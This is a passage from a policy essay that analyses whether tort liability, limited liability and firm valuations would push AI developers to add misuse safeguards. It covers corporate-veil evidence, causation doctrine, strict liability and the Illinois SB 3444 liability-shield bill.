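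A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent was liable under the federal Superfund law for cleaning up a subsidiary's toxic site if the parent itself operated the polluting facility, but that ordinary oversight of the subsidiary was not enough. The case concerned a pollution statute, so it does not settle who would pay for misuse of an AI model. By analogy, though, a parent whose own staff trained the model or ran its misuse filters would find it harder to blame everything on a subsidiary.

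### Small firms in hazardous industries

If firms respond to liability by dividing themselves up, more small companies should appear in dangerous industries when liability rises. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included changes to liability rules in the early 1970s. It measured an industry's danger by how often workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more hazardous industries. Che and Spier describe the result as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations. Ringleb and Wiggins attribute the result to large companies leaving dangerous work to small specialists instead of doing it themselves.

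The increase in small firms could also have come from new entrepreneurs, without any large company divesting. In the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues, a small firm that would go bankrupt after an accident has lower expected costs than a rich competitor that would have to pay in full. If size brings no savings in production or safety, small firms drive out large ones once liability applies. Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries, as Hansmann and Kraakman note, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Under either one, liability would have moved dangerous work to firms less able to pay damages.

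Later studies make it doubtful that this is the usual response. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe overall. Smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, which suggests that they may have specialized in riskier work, though their number had not necessarily grown. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) reports that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability. Brooks argues that nearly insolvent contractors take poor care, and that the resulting accidents can cost the hiring company more than it saves by contracting out.

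Some firms have even put more assets at risk. Gormley and Matsa's *Growing out of trouble?* studied companies that faced liability for workers' exposure to newly identified carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash, particularly if their own finances were weak. Their share prices fell when they announced the purchases, and Gormley and Matsa conclude that managers were mainly protecting themselves from their firms' risks. Shareholders may gain from a lower cap on liability, but managers who want to keep their jobs may prefer a company that can survive a lawsuit.

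### Pollution after Bestfoods

The *Bestfoods* decision allowed a more direct test because it changed the law in only part of the country. Before 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions held parent companies liable if they controlled, or could have controlled, a polluting subsidiary. Courts elsewhere already required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, in a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main estimates compare plants that belonged to the same parent and used the same chemicals.

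In the five years after the decision, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to other plants. At plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Across the whole sample, plants also made roughly 16% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity.

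The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker credit, where a parent's protection from liability is most likely to matter. It was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress or had executives whose pay rose with the volatility of its shares. Both patterns fit the view of equity as an option. But Akey and Appel warn that the plants they compared in these smaller groups differed in several other ways.

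A local recession or a change in public attitudes probably doesn't explain the rise in pollution, because in the same regions, emissions did not rise at plants that had no parent company. The results were also similar when the authors compared only neighboring states. Companies may have moved some polluting work from one plant to another without polluting more in total, but this apparently doesn't explain the whole effect. When the authors combined plants that belonged to the same parent and industry, the estimated effect shrank to about 3% or 4%.

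The government's behavior is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency may have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries once it could no longer expect their parent companies to pay. Plants would then have faced a lower risk of enforcement as well as of liability. Protecting parents from liability would still be the original cause, but the result would not isolate the effect of the parents' own incentives.

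The size of the effect can't be used to predict what AI developers would do. Superfund cleanups cost $43 million on average, and a separate law continued to regulate waste at working plants, so the decision weakened only one of several reasons companies had to be careful. *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, a research summary from the Strategic Management Society, gives a larger figure, with each additional layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier operations may have more reason to add layers.

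### What AI developers could do

AI developers already have limited liability, and more of their owners are now ordinary investors. *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, that Anthropic followed in November, and that OpenAI is preparing to do so in 2027.

A developer could also put a model into a subsidiary, borrow against its data centers, or rent its computers instead of owning them. These arrangements would reduce what victims could collect. They would not prove that the developer meant to avoid paying victims, because companies borrow and lease for many ordinary reasons.

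Subsidiaries would shield a specialized AI company less than they shielded shipowners. A tanker fleet can be divided so that if one ship spills oil, the owner loses only that ship. If most of an AI company's value comes from the same models that create the risk, moving them into a subsidiary exposes most of that value too. A company with large businesses outside AI has more to protect. Parekh reports that SpaceX and Tesla are discussing a merger that would create a company worth more than $3 trillion. If the merged company were itself liable for misuse of its AI models, its value would exceed the $2 trillion at which the safeguard becomes worth buying under negligence. If only an AI subsidiary worth less than $2 trillion were liable, the safeguard would not be worth buying, no matter how much the rocket and car businesses were worth.

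## How much an AI developer and its owners could lose

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). If damages for a misuse catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, its owners would lose the full value of their shares, but victims would probably collect much less than that value. Most of the company's value comes from profits that investors expect in later years, and a company blamed for a catastrophe might never earn them.

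In Shavell's model, the amount a firm loses equals the amount its victims receive. For an AI developer, these amounts can differ by more than a trillion dollars. The owners' possible loss determines how strongly damages deter the company, while the amount victims could collect determines how well damages compensate them.

### The owners' stake

Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the owners' stake by about $18 billion. The shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), then recovered to $111.78 on December 2 and nearly $120 the next day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday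 High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The owners' stake therefore rose from about $1.3 trillion to more than $2.1 trillion in less than two weeks.

In the safeguard example, a developer buys the safeguard under negligence only if it has at least $2 trillion to lose. At these valuations, Anthropic would have had too little to lose in late November and just enough in early December, although its models had presumably become no more dangerous in between. That amount could easily fall below the threshold again. AI shares dropped sharply on December 4 after reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

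OpenAI is still privately owned and has no daily share price, so the best guide to its value is the $852 billion valuation at which it raised money earlier in 2026, reported in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Closes Record $122 Billion Funding Round at $852 Billion Valuation*. In the table, the figures for SpaceX and Microsoft come from ABC News. Those for Alphabet and Meta come from Trout and are rougher and older.

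| Developer | Value of the owners' shares | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Share sale, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | About $2 trillion | December 2, 2026 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | Funding round, earlier in 2026 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $1.95 trillion | November 19, 2026 |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | November 19, 2026 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Low trillions | Mid-2025 |
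| Meta | Low trillions | Mid-2025 |

Apple led the trillion-dollar companies in November at $5.1 trillion, so the owners of every listed AI developer had less than that to lose.

The table includes businesses of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX that have little to do with AI models. Those businesses are at stake only if the parent company is itself liable. Some of these companies also own part of a competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among seven companies that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. If one of Anthropic's models helped someone carry out a catastrophe, these investors would lose no more than their Anthropic shares because of limited liability.

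### What victims could collect

Cash is the easiest asset for victims to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing with regulators, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, estimated that the public and private sales could together raise up to $118 billion if the banks running the public sale used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) later confirmed that they had used it in full. The company therefore had roughly $250 billion, less whatever it had spent since the date of the filing's figures, and owed $6.2 billion.

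Anthropic's reported loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 is a poor guide to its ability to pay damages. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did those future shares, and accounting rules counted the increase as a loss although no money left the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

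The $250 billion is about an eighth of Anthropic's value on December 2. Investors valued the company at about 30 times its yearly revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so most of the remaining value depended on future growth. Trout notes that a young AI company's main assets are its software, its brand and its staff's knowledge, which are hard to sell when the company fails. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

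A catastrophe would make these assets even harder to sell. A buyer might not want a model that had helped kill thousands of people, and a government might forbid its use. Computers would keep more of their value, but they are worth little compared with a valuation in the trillions of dollars. Trout estimated in 2025 that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer were worth about $4 billion, and that a million chips would be worth about $27 billion.

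Victims could receive more than the company's cash. A bankruptcy court could sell the business to another company, or keep it running and give the victims its shares. Suppose the company was worth $2 trillion before the catastrophe, of which $250 billion was cash. If a quarter of the other $1.75 trillion in value survived, victims could collect about $690 billion before other creditors took their share. If none survived, they could collect only the $250 billion. The owners would lose $2 trillion in either case, as long as the damages exceeded what was left.

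Selling new shares would help a developer that was short of cash, but not one that owed more than it was worth. A company still worth $1.5 trillion could probably pay a $500 billion judgment by selling shares, because the buyers would own part of a business worth more than its debts. If it owed $3 trillion, nobody would buy the shares, because the money would go to the victims and the shares would be worthless.

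Suppliers would also compete with victims for what remained. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's leases and other contracts commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. A bankrupt American company can generally abandon such contracts, but the suppliers can then claim for their losses, and their claims usually rank equally with those of accident victims. Suppose the company has $250 billion left and suppliers claim the full $900 billion. Victims would receive about $132 billion if their claims totaled $1 trillion, and about $229 billion if their claims totaled $10 trillion, because the suppliers' claims would then be a small part of the total.

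Suppliers would probably claim much less than $900 billion, since they could rent many of the computers to someone else. But if the catastrophe reduced demand for AI in general, they would find fewer customers and claim more. The contracts also use up cash before any catastrophe, because the company pays rent every month and gets nothing that victims could seize except any improvement in its models.

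OpenAI depends even more on raising new money. The Deep Dive reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, down from an earlier $1.4 trillion. The research company Sacra cites a Financial Times report that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in. Xinhua puts OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate of about $50 billion. The amount victims could collect would therefore depend heavily on how recently OpenAI had raised money.

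The older technology companies could pay more. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets (assets minus debts) in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, and yearly revenues of a similar size. Their advertising, software and cloud businesses might also keep most of their value after an AI catastrophe, which would give victims more to collect than the companies' cash and buildings.

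### How much a catastrophe could cost

Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that no single AI company could pay for a large enough disaster. The paper cites a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. This consists of about $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion for early deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting physical illness and $1.6 trillion for harm to mental health.

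The figure for early deaths was based on 625,000 deaths at $7 million each. American deaths later passed one million, and federal agencies now use higher values per death. At the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of $13.2 million, a million deaths would amount to $13.2 trillion, not counting illness or lost output.

Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life and base it on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. This measure is suitable for deciding how much a developer should spend on precautions, but not for predicting what a court would award. Damages for a death usually depend on what the family lost, such as the dead person's earnings and support, and vary between states.

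Courts might also exclude much of the lost output from damages. American courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses, such as those of a restaurant that closes during an epidemic, when the defendant has not injured the owner or damaged the property. Without lost output, the estimate for COVID-19 falls to about $8.5 trillion for the United States alone, which is still more than the stock-market value of any AI developer.

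An attack on infrastructure could cost less than a pandemic but still more than a developer has in cash. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge examined a hypothetical cyberattack that damaged 50 generators and cut off electricity to 93 million people in the northeastern United States. They estimated that it would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

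The next table compares these harms with Anthropic's approximate cash, the value of its shares on December 2 and the value of Microsoft's shares. It values each death at $13.2 million.

| Harm | Cost | Anthropic's cash ($250 billion) | Anthropic's equity ($2 trillion) | Microsoft's equity ($3.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $1.3 billion | Below | Below | Below |
| 10,000 deaths | $132 billion | Below | Below | Below |
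| Northeastern blackout | $243 billion | About equal | Below | Below |
| Northeastern blackout, extreme version | Over $1 trillion | Above | Below, if not far over $1 trillion | Below, if not far over $1 trillion |
| 100,000 deaths | $1.3 trillion | Above | Below | Below |
| COVID-19 in the United States, early deaths only | $4.4 trillion | Above | Above | Above |
| One million deaths | $13.2 trillion | Above | Above | Above |
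| COVID-19 in the United States, all costs | $16 trillion | Above | Above | Above |

On these figures, Anthropic's cash would run out at about 19,000 deaths and its equity at about 150,000. Microsoft's equity would run out at about 290,000. The harm from an attack that killed 100,000 people would exceed Anthropic's cash but not its equity, so its owners would have good reason to prevent such an attack if they expected a court to hold the company liable. But if the company lost most of its value afterward, victims would go largely uncompensated.

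For a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, both deterrence and compensation would fall far short. Anthropic's owners would lose at most an amount equal to an eighth of the harm, and the company's cash would cover less than 2% of it.

### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout reached a more optimistic conclusion by asking whether an AI developer would be judgment-proof if a court ordered it to pay a smaller sum, about $20 billion. Trout chose this amount because it seemed to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and because using it avoided the need to estimate how much harm AI might do.

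In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid the judgment, since each had net assets many times larger. Trout thought that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere could plausibly go bankrupt. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and OpenAI, worth $300 billion, might have had to raise money to pay, and Trout was unsure whether investors would provide it or try to pull out their money.

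xAI seemed safer to Trout, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. But limited liability means that Musk would not have had to pay xAI's damages. He could have chosen to rescue the company, and he would have had a financial reason to do so only if it was still worth more than it owed.

Trout's valuations are now badly out of date, and current ones make the test easier to pass. Anthropic has enough cash to pay a $20 billion judgment about 12 times over. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose value is nearly 100 times the judgment. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation suggests it could sell enough shares to pay, provided investors still believed in its future. The smallest developers might still fail the test, but a judgment of this size no longer threatens the developers of the leading American models.

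Trout had earlier presented judgment-proofness as the AI industry's main problem, but was surprised to conclude that it is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. The conclusion is convincing for harms of about $20 billion, but at $13.2 million per death, that covers only about 1,500 deaths. A company that can easily pay $20 billion can still face only a fraction of the cost of a pandemic, which is 800 times larger on Friedman's figure. The limit on what insurers can cover is useful for deciding how much insurance to require, but it doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do.

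Trout also thinks that neither Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Musk would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout infers that something other than limited assets must explain their behavior.

But the judgment-proof model gives the same answer, so the thought experiment cannot show that the model is wrong. In the safeguard example, an extra $80 billion at stake would raise the yearly saving under strict liability by only $40 million, while the safeguard costs $2 billion. A developer worth $852 billion would refuse it with or without the extra cash. A better test is whether Altman or Musk would act differently if his company had to pay the full $10 trillion, and it is much harder to be confident that the answer is no.

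### Racing for market share

Trout's main alternative explanation is competition. The first company to build a much better model might win a large share of an enormous market, while a startup that falls behind might lose its investors and close. Preventing rare disasters brings in few customers, so companies have less commercial reason to work on it than on everyday faults such as invented facts. Friedman compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it expects its rivals to do the same, though all would prefer to be careful.

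Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that companies neglect rare disasters. It doesn't show whether competition or limited assets is the cause, because either would lead to the same neglect.

Suppose two developers each have half of a $2 trillion market, and each has $1 trillion to lose. Each could delay its next model for more testing, which would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the delay would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $0.5 billion, because it could not pay more than $1 trillion. If its rival did not wait, the developer would also lose some of the market.

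| Share of the market lost by waiting alone | Value lost | Would a developer with $1 trillion to lose wait? | Would it wait if it had to pay the full $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| 1% | $20 billion | No | No |

If a developer would lose 0.1% of the market by waiting, the asset cap determines whether it waits, because a developer liable for the whole harm would wait despite the race. If it would lose 1%, even full liability wouldn't make it wait, although neither developer would lose any of the market if both waited. Trout's explanation is therefore more persuasive for long delays, which could give a rival a lasting lead, than for misuse filters, which cost money but need not delay a release for long.

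Some founders may care about more than profit. Trout notes that the leaders of AI companies often describe building machines as capable as humans as a turning point for humanity. A founder who believes that everyone would be in danger if the wrong company built them first might accept any financial risk to stay ahead. Larger damages, or any other remedy that works only by making risk more expensive, would do little to deter such a founder.

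Founders can also have enough control to act on such beliefs. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and interprets its filing to mean that the company is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. But founders still need money from people who care about returns. OpenAI, for example, expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns, so it cannot ignore the return investors demand. If investors had more to lose from a catastrophe, they would demand a higher return from developers that took larger risks. Limited liability weakens that pressure by capping investors' losses.

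### Future profits

Trout also objects that the judgment-proof model counts only a company's current assets. A bankrupt company would also lose the profits it expected to earn later, which gives it more reason to be careful. This is a sound objection to measuring Anthropic's incentives by its $250 billion in cash, but it does not raise the limit above $2 trillion, because the share price already includes the profits that investors expect.

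The prospect of losing these profits can deter a developer even if no court ever holds it liable. Customers might abandon a company whose model helped with an attack, and its shares would fall before any trial. But if the attack itself wiped out 60% of the shares' value, a later judgment could cost the owners only the remaining 40%. The share price does not fully capture other reasons for care, which are damage to executives' own reputations, new regulation of the industry and the personal danger of living through a pandemic.

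Decision-makers may also value the company differently from the market. A founder who expects far larger profits than investors do has more to lose than the share price implies. An employee who has sold shares has less to lose, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic's share sale allows employees to begin selling theirs. The leaders of a struggling startup may have the least to lose. If they expect the company to close unless its next model succeeds, they already expect to lose most of what a catastrophe would take from them, so the prospect of future profits would do little to make them careful.

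## Whether a developer would be held liable for a user's attack

Even a rich developer pays nothing for an attack unless a court holds it liable. A developer's expected liability is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the victims win in court, times the smaller of the damages and the developer's assets. The developer's assets are therefore only the second limit on deterrence, after the victims' chance of winning.

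In the safeguard example, if the developer with $1.5 trillion has a 30% chance of losing in court, the safeguard saves it $0.225 billion a year under strict liability instead of $0.75 billion. No developer would buy the safeguard under that rule, because the chance of losing would have to be at least 40%, as calculated earlier. Under negligence, a developer with a 30% chance of losing would buy it only if it had about $6.7 trillion, more than any listed company was worth in November 2026. Microsoft, worth $3.8 trillion, would buy it under negligence only if its chance of losing were at least 53%.

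The 30% is invented, because no American court has yet ruled on a catastrophe of this kind. But a low figure is easy to reach, because victims in a negligence case have to prove duty, breach, cause in fact and proximate cause. If they had a 75% chance of proving each one, and the four were independent, they would win 32% of the time.

### Duty and breach

American law generally imposes a duty of care on anyone whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but it rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. OpenAI relied on the second rule when it argued in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn. Victims of a misuse catastrophe would instead argue that the developer's own conduct created the risk, because it released a poorly protected model.

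Courts sometimes require people to protect strangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs similarly allege that OpenAI knew what a user was planning and warned no one. But an AI company's relationship with its users is much looser than a therapist's with a patient, and if an attacker hides their purpose, the company has nothing to warn about.

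A breach is a failure to take reasonable care. Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard testing before releasing a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model, getting around its safeguards, and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He thinks a court would probably not find the developer negligent, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also describes negligence as hard to prove while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practices are. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can nonetheless push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

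Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how an AI system works, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is weaker for misuse because a skilled attacker may get past even a careful developer's filters, whereas a properly built car should not run red lights.

In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that if a developer's safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share liability, even if someone else's actions also helped cause it. This standard is close to ordinary negligence. Weil objects that a developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

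Victims could also claim that the model was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let such a claim over a teenager's suicide go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that AI companies now face real liability for how they design their systems. But plaintiffs who allege a defective design usually have to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, so they face much the same difficulty as in proving negligence.

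### Whether the attacker needed the model

Cause in fact means that the harm would not have happened without the developer's negligence. Under the causation defense discussed earlier, the victims may have to show that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attacker. They also have to show that the attacker needed the model, since a trained biologist, for example, might have found the same instructions in scientific journals.

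Civil courts generally require victims to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of succeeding alone and a 10% chance with a model's help. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is (10 − 6) ÷ 10, or 40%, so the victims lose their case against the developer. If the model's help raises the chance of success to 13% instead, that probability is about 54%, and the victims can win full damages. When the evidence is purely statistical, the developer owes nothing unless the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success. The developer in the first example would therefore pay nothing, even though its model accounted for 40% of the expected harm.

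Chat records could change the result by showing, for example, that the attacker was stuck until the model solved a particular problem. But the developer could reply that the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model. If courts accepted this reply, no company would be liable for dangerous help that several of them offered. Judges might reject the reply for that reason, but it becomes more plausible as more companies build equally capable models.

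### When a crime intervenes

A negligent developer whose model was essential to an attack can still escape liability if a court decides that the attacker's crime, and not the negligence, was the legal cause (or "proximate cause") of the harm. The legal research institute LawAI warns that existing law may treat a bad actor's deliberate crimes, or changes to a model, as intervening causes that relieve the developer of liability.

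Some of the closest precedents concern bombs made from fertilizer. Federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of suits against fertilizer manufacturers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. They reasoned in part that the manufacturers could not have been expected to foresee such crimes. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing over the September 11 attacks, because the crash of a hijacked airplane was a foreseeable result of poor security.

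A developer that has tested whether its model can help make biological weapons, and has installed filters to block such help, resembles the airlines more than the fertilizer makers, because it could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the misuse. A developer that never ran the tests could make that claim more plausibly, though a jury might consider its failure to test negligent in itself.

Victims who win may still be unable to collect everything from the developer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that some states let a victim collect the whole judgment from any one defendant, so the developer effectively pays the attacker's share too. Other states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. A jury there might put 90% of the blame on the attacker, leaving the developer owing $1 trillion of a $10 trillion loss.

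If the developer with $1.5 trillion owed 10% of the harm, it would lose $1 trillion, only a third less than it would otherwise lose. Dividing the blame would also give it some reason to limit the damage. The response program, which would contain the harm to $5 trillion, saved this developer nothing when it owed the full amount. With a 10% share, the program would cut what the developer owes from $1 trillion to $0.5 trillion and save it $0.5 billion a year, still less than the program's $2 billion cost.

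### Lent cars and guns

Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. This rule, called negligent entrustment, applies to people who supply something to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. A developer that keeps serving a user after its monitoring has flagged plans for violence is in a similar position. It may have less excuse than the car's owner, who cannot stop the car once the friend is driving, because it can cut off the user's access at any time.

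The comparison does not help when the attacker gave no warning signs. It could also discourage developers from monitoring users, because they would be liable for what they learned. Courts could reduce this problem by treating monitoring as part of reasonable care, so that a developer would also be liable for what it should have known.

By contrast, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun manufacturers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, although it still allows suits against sellers for negligent entrustment. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously relied on the act to reject Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that drug cartels had obtained.

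Congress has passed no such law for AI developers. Weil also thinks the two cases differ, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that block harmful uses and allow good ones. The difference is one of degree, since the same question about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and a filter often has to allow or block it without information about who is asking.

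### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing frontier models (the most capable ones) as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove a breach of duty. An activity usually qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil says in the AXRP interview that a judge decides whether an activity qualifies, while a jury decides whether a defendant breached its duty. A single ruling by a state's highest court could therefore settle the question for later cases in that state.

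Strict liability can apply even when a criminal sets off the danger. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide evidence of their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable for the damage. It reasoned that thieves had broken in several times before, and that it was not extraordinary for them to destroy the evidence. A developer whose users had often tried to get past its filters might find it hard to argue that its case was different.

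Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is another obstacle. Very few companies train frontier models, but much of the public uses them, and the result may depend on whether a judge considers the activity to be training or use. American courts have generally refused to treat making or selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. A developer could make the same argument about its users, although it has far more control over a model that runs on its own computers than a gun maker has over a gun it has sold.

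These objections are weaker if a court applies strict liability more narrowly, only to models shown to be capable of helping design pathogens. Ramakrishnan accepts that this kind of case could plausibly qualify. Few users need that ability, and it could cause enormous harm.

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and that the attacker's crime did not relieve the developer of liability. With a 75% chance of proving each, they would win 56% of the time, compared with 32% under negligence. But as in Shavell's model, a developer that is equally likely to lose under either rule has less reason to buy the safeguard under strict liability, and this outweighs the victims' better odds. A developer would need about $7.1 trillion for the safeguard to be worth buying under strict liability, and $6.3 trillion under negligence. If a negligent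 developer could show which catastrophes the safeguard would have missed, strict liability would give the stronger incentive, because no developer would then buy the safeguard under negligence, however rich it was.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, change and run it. American tort law has no separate rules for these models, but a claim would often be harder to prove. The developer cannot see what users do with their own copies, so it has no chat records for victims to use as evidence. It also cannot cut off a dangerous user, which makes negligent entrustment a poor fit. Its most important decision is whether to publish the weights, and Weil expects courts not to consider release decisions when they assess negligence.

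An attacker may also have removed the safeguards or used a version that someone else had modified. LawAI's warning about intervening causes covers such changes, but Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even for a somewhat modified model. His view seems reasonable when the change was easy to foresee, as the removal of safeguards usually is. If another company made the modified version, victims might also be able to sue that company, but it may be small and have little money.

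Other effects of publishing weights are too indirect to support a lawsuit. Weil sees no plausible claim against a developer whose published model helps competitors catch up, which prompts the leading company to rush out a dangerous product.

### The Illinois proposal for a shield

A legislature can also remove most of the liability by statute. Illinois considered doing this for the largest harms in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill applies to "critical harms" that a frontier model causes or materially enables. A critical harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the AI that involves no meaningful human intervention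 and would be a crime if a human did it.

A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. This protection would cover a pandemic that an attacker started with a model's help, but apparently not a blackout caused by hackers who directed the model themselves.

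The bill would have made liability fall as the harm grew, since a negligent developer could owe damages for a biological attack with 90 victims but nothing for one with 100,000. In the safeguard example, adding the safeguard would not reduce the damages the developer owed unless a court considered omitting it reckless. The bill also required developers to follow their protocols only before release, so a developer that later let its monitoring lapse could still be protected from liability if the lapse was careless but not reckless.

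Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because it would be very hard to prove that a company had acted intentionally. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

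ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), which compares ways of handling harm from AI agents, makes a better argument for immunity. Companies that do not fear lawsuits may be more open about their practices, so a government can offer immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. SB 3444 required little in exchange. Developers had to state whether and how they would use outside assessors, but they did not have to use any, and they could redact what they published.

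The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 after several extended deadlines. In July the governor signed a different law that requires large AI companies to develop risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). That law could make negligence easier to prove, since a jury could compare what a company did with what its own framework and auditors recommended.

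### The federal government and pending lawsuits

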